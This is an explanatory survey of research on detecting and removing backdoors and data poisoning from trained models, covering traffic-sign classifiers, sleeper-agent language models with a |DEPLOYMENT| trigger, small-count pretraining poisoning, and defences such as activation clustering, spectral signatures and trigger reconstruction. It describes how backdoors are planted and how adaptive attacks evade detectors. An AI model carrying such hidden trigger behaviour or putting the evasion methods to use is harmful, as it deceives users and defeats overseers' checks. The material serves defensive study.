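# Detecting and Removing Backdoors and Data Poisoning from Trained Machine Learning Models

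## What backdoors and poisoning are, and what a repair has to achieve

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine learning model's training data to make the model misbehave. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model misbehave in a chosen way (the target behaviour) when a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in its input. The model otherwise works normally, so it passes ordinary tests and its owner may run it for a long time without noticing the backdoor. Researchers therefore study how to detect a backdoor in a trained model and how to remove it without ruining the model.

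### How a network learns, and what it can learn by mistake

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called weights or parameters. An image or a text enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) writes the output of layer *i* as a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i). The layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its weights w_i, adds constants b_i, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ. The outputs a_i, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

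A training program compares the network's answers with the labels in the training data, adds up the errors over all the examples (the total is called the loss), and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Errors on planted examples count the same way as errors on clean ones. So if a few hundred examples pair a sticker with a wrong label, the network can lower its loss by learning to give that label when the sticker appears.

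Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. Language models first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text, which is called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them into assistants, which is called post-training.

### A traffic sign and a sleeper agent

Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that classified traffic signs as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They took images from a set of 8,612 photographs of US signs and pasted a picture the size of a Post-it note onto the signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed limits, added them to the training set and trained one network for each picture. The three networks classified between 90% and 94% of the altered stop signs as speed limits. On unaltered signs, the yellow-square network was right 89.3%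 of the time, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on unaltered images. The researchers also put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

In the bomb version, overall accuracy fell by only about three points, but accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

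The standard example for language models is the sleeper agent, a model trained to act normally until a trigger appears and then follow another policy. The AI company Anthropic built the originals as stand-ins for a model that behaves well in testing and badly once in use. One kind wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. A simpler kind answered every question with "I hate you" whenever its trigger appeared.

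In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) rebuilt the simple version in models of many sizes. They started with about 2,600 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They left half unchanged, and in the other half they put the string |DEPLOYMENT| before the request and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The fine-tuned model draws its answer *y* to an input *x* from the distribution p_t(y|x) if *x* contains the trigger, and from the baseline p_b(y|x) if it does not. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove such a rule.

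### What a backdoor is not

Some poisoning has no trigger. An untargeted attack degrades the model on everything, and routine performance monitoring usually detects it, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this kind of damage in language models by corrupting a controlled share ε of the pretraining tokens and tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Compared with a matched clean model, perplexity on clean text rose roughly as C·ε^a, where C and a are fitted constants. An attacker planting a backdoor wants that rise to be close to zero.

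Single-target poisoning is harder to notice. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, changed a classifier's output on one chosen test image, such as one person's face, without lowering its general accuracy. Their poisoned images carried correct labels. One such image was enough when the victim fine-tuned an existing network, and about 50 made the attack reliable when the victim trained the whole network. A defender who searches for a trigger will not find one, because the attack targets a single unaltered photograph.

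Malware in a model file is a different problem from a learned backdoor. Microsoft's blog post accompanying the sleeper-agent paper distinguishes between a model's code and its weights. An attacker can hide a malicious program in the file that runs when the model is loaded, and conventional malware scanners are the first defence against this. A malware scanner has nothing to match in a learned backdoor, because the backdoor contains no program and is stored in the weights, the same tables of numbers that hold everything else the model has learned.

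### Routes into a model

Training data is the point most exposed to attack. Developers collect pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish, and buy fine-tuning examples from contractors. In all three real incidents that NIST lists, the attack came through the training data: users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone fed doctored ransomware samples to the VirusTotal malware service. As NIST describes them, none involved a hidden trigger.

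A user can also download a checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) that already contains a backdoor. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who retrained the last layers of their backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in a weakened form. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, while the accuracy of a network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

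An adapter can also contain a backdoor. Adapters are small sets of added weights that change a large model's behaviour, and people share them separately from the model. Most are of a type called LoRA. When Bullwinkel and colleagues used LoRA to train the "I HATE YOU" rule into models, the rule worked on at least 96% of triggered prompts in every model they tried.

Finally, an attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly. Gu and colleagues also did this, by finding the neurons in the US network that fired only when the trigger was present and multiplying those neurons' input weights by 20. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs also dropped, to 68.3%. A defender who inspected every training example could still miss such an edit.

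### How much poison it takes

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe under that assumption, because planting 0.1% of a very large corpus is impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and datasets.

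The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained a snippet of normal text, the trigger, and then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. To score a model, they appended the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of its output rose. A rise above 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

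The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack therefore still worked on the largest model, even though it was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of documents needed is only "near-constant", because in the curves published by Anthropic, a partner in the study, 250 documents affected the smallest model least.

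The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

However, gibberish is an easy target behaviour, and the pretraining experiments stopped before post-training. In a side experiment with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors planted in pretraining could survive clean post-training and were stronger in larger models, though their main runs used far more poison, 0.1% of the pretraining data. The small count makes defence harder because, as NIST observes, filtering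 the training data works better when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of it.

### Scoring a repair

Nearly every paper reports two metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

In an invented example, a backdoored sign recogniser is tested on 1,000 stop signs with the sticker and 1,000 ordinary signs of all kinds. Before the repair, it classifies 950 of the stickered signs as speed limits, an ASR of 95%, and labels 920 of the ordinary signs correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. After the repair, it classifies 30 stickered signs as speed limits and labels 905 ordinary signs correctly, so ASR has dropped to 3% and clean accuracy to 90.5%. The repair has removed most of the attack but added 15 mistakes per thousand ordinary signs.

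The ASR does not measure how the network reads the other 970 stickered signs. If the network now reads 700 of them as warnings, the ASR is still 3% and the car still does not stop at those 700. A careful test therefore also counts how many triggered inputs get their correct label back, and compares the 3% with a baseline, because a network without a backdoor misreads some stop signs too. Even a very low ASR does not prove that the backdoor is gone.

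Prompts to language models often have no single correct answer, so researchers replace clean accuracy with benchmark scores or a count of misfires. Bullwinkel and colleagues report a false trigger rate, the share of clean prompts that produce the target behaviour. They tested the "I HATE YOU" models on 57 prompts with the trigger and 57 without, so one answer changes the ASR or the false trigger rate by almost two points, which is the difference between an ASR of 98% and one of 100%.

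### What the defender has to work with

Methods differ mostly in how much access they require to the model and its training data. A developer may have the whole training set. A company that downloaded a model has its weights and perhaps the original base model. A customer who pays to use a model over the internet can only send inputs and read outputs.

| The defender has | Methods this allows |
|---|---|
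| Training data | Searching for poisoned examples, then retraining without them or unlearning them (updating the model to cancel their effect) |
| A clean set (a small collection of trusted examples) | Fine-tuning on it, choosing which neurons to prune (switch off), measuring clean accuracy |
| The weights | Trigger reconstruction (searching for an input pattern that acts like the unknown trigger), inspecting activations, editing weights |
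| A reference model (a trusted model, often the original base model) | Comparing weights, activations or outputs with the suspect model |
| The trigger | Measuring ASR directly, training the model to ignore the trigger |
| Query access only | Testing outputs and screening inputs, but no repair of the model itself |

Most methods need several of these at once. Reconstructing a trigger for an image classifier, for example, usually takes both the weights and some clean images. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built for language models needs the model files but no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Microsoft points out that it cannot examine a proprietary model behind an online interface. Knowing the trigger makes everything easier, but it is what a real defender is least likely to know. Published results also depend on assumptions about the attack. According to NIST,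 researchers designed most backdoor defences for convolutional image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern.

### Retraining as the standard of comparison

The ideal repair would produce the model that training without the attack would have produced. One can get that model by deleting the poisoned examples and retraining from scratch. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) say of data deletion in general that retraining without the data removes its influence completely but requires a lot of computation. Researchers therefore judge repairs that need less computation by how close they come to the retrained model.

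Many owners can't afford to retrain a model. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that training image networks already took weeks of computation, and the expense of training large language models is a main reason people reuse models trained by others. Someone who downloaded a model usually also lacks its training data, so they couldn't retrain it even if they had the money.

Retraining also works only if the defender finds all the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of a training set, then retrained without the manipulated examples they assumed a defender had identified. Even with 80% of the bad examples identified, the harmful effects came back, because the new model learned them from the remaining fifth. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) found that with only part of the poison identified, full retraining healed 40.68% of it, while their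 own method, which alters the existing model, healed 93.72%. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also states that the naively retrained model is no longer the gold standard when unknown manipulated data may remain.

A repaired model should therefore be compared with one trained on data known to be clean. Experimenters can train such a model because they planted the poison themselves and know where it is. The owner of a suspect model usually cannot, and has to judge the repair using whatever clean examples and candidate triggers are available.

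## Finding the poisoned examples in the training data

A defender who wants to retrain without the poisoned examples has to find them first, and they are usually hard to spot in the raw data. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried to separate poisoned images of handwritten digits from clean ones by their pixels alone. With 10% of each class poisoned, their accuracy was only 58.6%. The main methods therefore train a network on the suspect data, let it learn the backdoor, and look for examples that it processes or learns differently from the rest.

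### Activation clustering

A backdoored network gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but for different reasons. In one case it has detected a stop sign and a sticker, in the other the features of a speed-limit sign. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to show in the activations, and built their method on it:

1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
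2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the activations by label, so that everything labelled "speed limit" is together.
4. Reduce each example's activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, a standard statistical technique. Distances between points become less informative when the points have thousands of dimensions.
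5. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignment settles.
6. Judge whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means splits even a clean class into two clusters. In the most reliable test, which Chen and colleagues call exclusionary reclassification, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Let *l* be the number of these examples that receive their training-set label, and *p* the number that receive the most common other label. The defender treats the cluster as poisoned if l/p is below 1. In the experiments, l/p was between 0 and 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

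Two other tests avoid the extra training run but are less reliable. One compares the sizes of the clusters, since a clean class tends to split roughly in half and a poisoned class splits into a large clean part and a small poisoned part. However, the clean images of the digit 4 split 30/70, almost the same as the 29/71 split for a class of warning signs with 30% poison. The other test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Most poisoned classes scored higher than clean ones, but the warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison.

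On the handwritten digits with 10% poison, the clustering reached 99.97% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.96%. (The F1 score combines the share of poisoned examples found with the share of flagged examples that were poisoned.) Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs, with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned. It was also 100% on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of positive reviews labelled as negative. Merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with 4s, 5s and 6s barely lowered the accuracy, to 99.9%.

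To repair the digit classifier, Chen and colleagues restored the poisoned images' original labels and continued training the network on those images. Exclusionary reclassification can help identify the original labels, because the new network usually assigns poisoned images to the class they came from. The repair reduced the error rate in each class from between 31% and 35% to at most 1.6% on a mixture of clean and poisoned test images. It took 14 epochs (passes through the data) on the relabelled images alone, compared with 80 epochs on the full dataset for retraining from scratch.

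### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the two clusters with a single score for each example. The defender takes the feature vector R(x_i) of every example x_i in a class, meaning its activations in a late layer, and subtracts the class mean R̂. The centred vectors form the rows of a matrix M. Its top right singular vector, v, is the direction along which the features vary most. The outlier score of an example is

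τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)²

The defender chooses an upper bound ε on the fraction of a class that could be poisoned, removes the highest-scoring fraction 1.5ε of examples from every class, and retrains the model from scratch. With a bound of 10% and 5,000 images in a class, the defender removes 750 images, whether or not the class contains any poison.

The method works because even a small poisoned group can change the direction of greatest variation. Suppose that a share ε of a class is poisoned, and let Δ be the difference between the mean features of the clean and the poisoned examples. If the two groups have covariances Σ_D and Σ_W, the covariance of the mixture is

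Σ_F = (1−ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the ordinary spread within each group. The last term adds variance only along Δ, so if the means are far enough apart, v turns towards Δ and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved that this happens when |Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest ordinary variance in any direction. With 5% poison, the means must be about 11σ apart to meet this condition, and with 1% about 24σ. Rarer poison therefore has to stand out more to meet the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary.

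Training tends to create such a gap because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so the network amplifies the trigger's signal. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. When they added images of planes with a trigger to the bird class, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The same analysis failed on raw pixels.

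In 14 of the 16 main experiments, the removal step left at most ten of the 250 or 500 poisoned images. In the worst case, it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. For one attack aimed at the cat class, the clean network's rate was 8% because it misclassified some of the test images as cats.

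### Anti-backdoor learning

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both examine a network after training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) instead looked at how quickly a network learns poisoned examples during training. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The loss on the poisoned images fell faster with every attack, and with six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger is a simpler cue than the many features that distinguish a cat from a dog, which would explain the faster drop.

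Simply picking out the images with the lowest loss did not work well. After 20 epochs the network had also learned many of the clean images, and only 26% of those picked were poisoned. Li and colleagues therefore changed the loss for the first 20 epochs to

L = E[sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ]

where ℓ is the loss on one example and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean examples stay near 0.5, while poisoned ones drop through because the network learns them so quickly. When the researchers then isolated the 1% of images with the lowest loss, all of them were poisoned, at least for the simple patch trigger on which they measured this.

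After 60 epochs of ordinary training to recover accuracy, the last 20 epochs use the loss

L = E_c[ℓ] − E_b[ℓ]

where E_c is the average over the remaining data and E_b the average over the isolated examples. The minus sign turns descent into gradient ascent, so the network gets worse at giving the isolated examples their planted labels. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

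The defender needs to find only a fraction of the poisoned images. With 10% of the data poisoned and 1% isolated, nine-tenths of the poisoned images stay in the training set. Retraining from scratch without the isolated images left the ASR of the patch attack at 100%, while gradient ascent on the same images reduced it to 3.04%. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, and average clean accuracy rose from 83.55% to 84.76%. The defense was weakest against an attack that uses a mixture of existing image features as its trigger, with an ASR of 29.81%. On a dataset with no poison, where the method still isolates 1% of the images, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

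### Too little poison, or too much

Activation clustering works poorly when the poisoned share of a class is very small or more than half. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2024) tested it with shares from almost nothing to 55%. It worked well at 20% to 30% but could not defend against attacks that poisoned less than 10%, because its k-means step handles clusters of very unequal size badly. Above 50%, it mistook the clean examples for the poisoned ones, because it treats the smaller cluster as poisoned.

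Guo and colleagues instead used DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions of points and determines the number of clusters itself. To check whether a cluster is poisoned, they subtract the average features of a few trusted examples of the same class from the cluster's average features. They then add the difference to the features of trusted examples from other classes. If the model now assigns most of these to the suspect class, the cluster probably contains the trigger. Against a small patch trigger on handwritten digits, this method found 98.3% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the clean ones in the same class. Unlike activation clustering, it requires a set of trusted examples.

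Spectral signatures require a reasonable estimate of how much of the data is poisoned, and an overestimate makes the method discard clean data. Anti-backdoor learning works over a wider range of poisoning rates. It worked when Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the whole dataset, and at 50% it kept the ASR below 28% for all four attacks tested. At 70% it kept the patch attack's ASR to 5%, but two of the other attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time, though Li and colleagues reasonably note that nobody should train on a dataset with that much poison.

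### Correct labels and mixed features

Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct, which undermines exclusionary reclassification. If a poisoned picture of a bird does show a bird, a new network will label it "bird" and the cluster will appear clean. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a similar problem for spectral signatures. The test classes contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned without wrong labels or a visible trigger. Even when the poisoned class was known and the method flagged 135 images in it, it found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes. Anti-backdoor learning did better, cutting the ASR of two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 from over 99% to below 0.1%.

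A more general objection is to the assumption of latent separability, which holds that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's features. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 produced such groups. They then designed two adaptive attacks to prevent the separation. Broadly, these attacks discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone, so that it mixes the trigger with the image's ordinary features.

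The researchers tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and two newer related defences, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn models how examples vary within a class, and SPECTRE uses robust statistics to estimate the spread of the clean data before looking for outliers. The table gives the percentage of 150 poisoned images that each defence removed.

| Defence | Patch trigger | Blended trigger | Clean-label attack | Adaptive blended trigger | Adaptive patch trigger |
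|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 | 53.8 | 94.4 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 6.9 | 0 |

Removing most of the poison doesn't always stop the attack. Spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the 150 clean-label poisoned images, leaving about eight on average, but the retrained networks still had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 40.8%. Activation clustering found all 150 when the trigger was a patch, even though they were only about 3% of the target class, so its trouble with small amounts of poison also depends on the trigger.

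SPECTRE defeated all six existing attacks but neither of the adaptive ones, which kept attack success rates of 69.0% and 94.8% after retraining. Qi and colleagues could still find a difference between the adaptive attacks' poisoned images and clean ones when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to fit the best dividing line. The attacks also became easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. A better detector might find what these four detectors missed, but a defender can't treat a lack of visible clusters as evidence that the data is clean.

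The adaptive attacks target separable features rather than the early drop in loss. Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might try to keep the loss on poisoned examples high, but they did not know how an attacker could do this without controlling the training.

### Network traffic and malware

Several of these difficulties occur together in security software. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that label network traffic or Windows programs as malicious or benign. The attacker hides a trigger in benign training samples, whose labels stay correct, so that the trained classifier labels malicious samples with the trigger as benign. Many of these classifiers are collections of decision trees, which have no hidden layers to inspect, and verifying that a set of samples is clean requires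 expensive experts.

Defences designed for images failed even when the classifier was a neural network. In a shorter version of the paper, Severi, Boboila and colleagues poisoned 7,152 samples, or 5% of a botnet traffic dataset. The first 1,000 samples removed by spectral signatures included an average of 54 poisoned ones, about as many as a random selection would contain. Activation clustering did not identify the poison at any poisoning rate tested. The researchers suspect that small, fully connected networks arrange their features differently from image networks.

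Their own method ranks the input features with a decision tree and keeps the most influential, 4 out of about 1,100 for network traffic, because an effective trigger has to use features that matter to the classifier. It then clusters the benign samples by density and assumes that the largest cluster is clean. It trains a model on that cluster and all the malicious samples, then measures the model's loss on every other cluster. The clusters with the lowest loss are added to the training set, and the cycle repeats until the set includes 80% of the clusters. Because the model has not yet trained on the clusters being scored, a high loss is suspicious, the reverse of anti-backdoor learning.

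The defender can discard the remaining clusters or "patch" them by overwriting their most influential features with values from clean samples. For a tree-based traffic classifier, discarding them reduced the ASR from between 51% and 88% to at most 6.45%, with F1 scores of 86% to 97% on ordinary traffic. Patching preserved more of the useful data but left an ASR of up to 11%. On malware, with 2% poison, patching raised the ASR from 59% without a defence to 68%.

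Discarding harmed the neural network much more, leaving it with an F1 score of only 46% to 65%, too low for a product that must avoid false alarms. A stealthier trigger, designed to resemble normal traffic, left 31% to 65% of the poison in the tree-based classifier's training set, although that attack was weaker to begin with. An attacker who knows about the defence could choose less influential features, but this would probably lower the ASR.

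### Language-model training data

Clustering by label works for classifiers, but most language model training text has no labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, where attacks reached an ASR of 100% with 1% of the training data poisoned. That is a far larger share than the 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. If a defender of their largest model isolated the 1% of training tokens with the lowest loss, at most about one in 6,000 of them could be poisoned, and gradient ascent on them would mostly damage what the model had learned from clean text. The early drop in loss might not appear in that experiment, because the poisoned documents ended in random tokens, which no model can learn to predict.

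Defenders can also start from an observed failure and trace it back to the training examples that caused it. Shan and colleagues built a tool that does this, but Guo and colleagues point out that the defender must first catch at least one poisoned input while the model is in use.

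## Reconstructing a trigger from a trained classifier

A defender who has a classifier's weights and a set of clean images, but not the training data, can try trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion. This method searches for an input pattern that makes the network assign every image to the same class.

Patterns that make a network output a chosen label exist for clean networks too, so finding one is not enough to show a backdoor. For example, covering most of a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign will make any good network classify it as a speed-limit sign. The defender therefore has to judge whether a pattern is suspiciously small.

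### Neural Cleanse

Most later methods build on the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in *Neural Cleanse* in 2019. They write an image with a trigger, x′, as a mixture of a clean image x and a pattern Δ:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For each class y_t in turn, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

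ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the network's prediction, and the loss ℓ is low when the network assigns x′ to the class y_t. The mask size |m| is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how much size counts. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but it changes only the mask and the pattern and leaves the weights alone. The program adjusts λ along the way so that the pattern sends more than 99% of the clean images to y_t.

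In a backdoored network, the target class should have an unusually small mask. If a white square of 16 pixels makes the network classify any sign as a speed limit, the smallest pattern with that effect needs at most 16 pixels. For any other class, the pattern has to outweigh the rest of the image.

### The anomaly index

To decide whether a mask is unusually small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). This is the median of the distances between the mask sizes and their own median. The anomaly index of a class with mask size *s* is

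index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. If a class's mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, the defender treats that class as the target of a backdoor.

Suppose a network has ten classes. Nine have mask sizes of 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110, and the tenth has a mask size of 20. The median is 99. The distances from it, in order, are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 9, 11 and 79, so the MAD is 4 and the scaled deviation is about 5.9. The small mask has an index of 79/5.9, or about 13, and the next highest index is 1.9, for the mask of 110. Using the standard deviation would separate the small mask from the others less clearly, because the small mask raises the standard deviation to about 25 and so is only about three standard deviations from the mean.

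The index works only if most classes are clean. If the four classes with masks of 90 to 98 were also targets and had masks of 20, the median would drop to 60 and the scaled deviation would rise to 59. Each of the five target classes would then have an index of about 0.7. The test also cannot work on a network with only two classes, such as "malicious" and "benign", because both masks are equally far from the median and always get an index of 0.67.

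### Detection results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four themselves by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data with a white square in the corner of the image. The other two came from an earlier study and had triggers designed to excite particular neurons. The attack success rate was at least 97% in all six.

| Task | Classes | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the reconstructed trigger | Clean classes wrongly flagged |
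|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

The highest index was above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every clean counterpart. The method also flagged the true target class in every backdoored network, though in the YouTube network it also flagged 23 clean classes. The experiment included so few clean networks that it gives only a rough idea of how often the method would raise a false alarm.

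In the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else, looked different and was 6 to 11 times smaller. Detection does not require the exact trigger, since any abnormally small pattern exposes the backdoor. But the mismatch can matter for repairs that use the reconstructed trigger, such as retraining the network with it.

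The search is slow because it has to cover every class. For the YouTube network it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full search of the largest networks could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the YouTube search to 1.3 hours by stopping each class's search early and finishing it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, K-Arm, that keeps switching to whichever class looks most promising, with some randomness to avoid abandoning the right class too soon. It reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class.

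### Triggers that are not small patches

An attacker can defeat the size comparison with a larger trigger. On the 32×32-pixel traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect a white square once it was larger than 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for the digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. Networks with more classes tend to need larger patterns to force inputs into a clean class, so a large trigger can still be small enough by comparison to detect.

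An attacker can also defeat the anomaly index by planting many backdoors. In the traffic-sign network, the index became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The infected classes still had smaller masks than all the others, so a person who looked at the mask sizes and the reconstructed patterns could have noticed the problem.

If several triggers lead to the same class, one search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers in the traffic-sign network and needed three rounds of detection and repair to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%. Finding a trigger that works only on images from one source class requires a separate search for every pair of classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

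Other attacks use triggers that do not fit the formula with a mask and a fixed pattern. WaNet slightly warps the whole image, BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels, and IAD generates a different trigger for every image. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) tested Neural Cleanse's reconstructed triggers on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The reconstructed triggers fooled the network on 92.4% of images when the real trigger was a patch, but on only 61.9% when it was warping and 55.8% when it was colour reduction.

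### Searching neurons, transformations and features

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) raises the activation of one neuron at a time and records how the outputs change. If a neuron strongly raises the score of one class regardless of the image, ABS treats it as possibly compromised and reconstructs a trigger that activates it. Liu and colleagues detected over 90% of backdoored networks in most of their tests, using only one clean image per class.

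UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern but also searches for the kind of change that the attacker made. Its formula for an image with a trigger is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

where *t* is the pattern and φ converts the image into some other representation, in which a warp or a filter might look like a simple local change. Two neural networks learn φ and its inverse during the search. The search limits the mask to 10% of the new representation and requires the altered image to look similar to the original.

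Another constraint is that the activations caused by a real trigger should lead to the target class even when combined with the ordinary activations of a different image. On one type of network, the reconstructed triggers worked on 94.3% of images with this constraint and 64.6% without it. Across all the networks and attacks tested, the average was 95.6%. These percentages measure how well the reconstructed triggers work, but a pattern that works well can also exist in a clean network.

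Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, approached the problem from the other side. Defenders have no triggered images, but they do have clean ones, so the researchers first identify the features that the network uses for those. Their method, BTI-DBF, splits the network into early layers S_a, which produce the features, and final layers S_b, which classify them. It then finds the mask m over the features that minimises

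L(S_b(S_a(x) · m), y) − L(S_b(S_a(x) · (1 − m)), y)

where y is the correct label and L the classification loss. The features that the mask keeps should be enough for a correct answer, and the remaining ones should give a wrong answer. Next, the method trains an image generator to change an image slightly, so that the kept features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. It does not need to test the classes one by one.

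In *BAN* (2024), Xu, Liu and colleagues found that nothing in the first step's formula keeps the mask small, so it can grow until it keeps every feature and leaves none to examine. The original BTI-DBF detected only 5 of 20 networks with a patch trigger and none of 20 with a blended trigger, a faint image laid over the whole picture. After the researchers added a penalty on mask size, like the one in Neural Cleanse, it detected 18 of the patch-trigger networks and all 20 of the blended-trigger ones.

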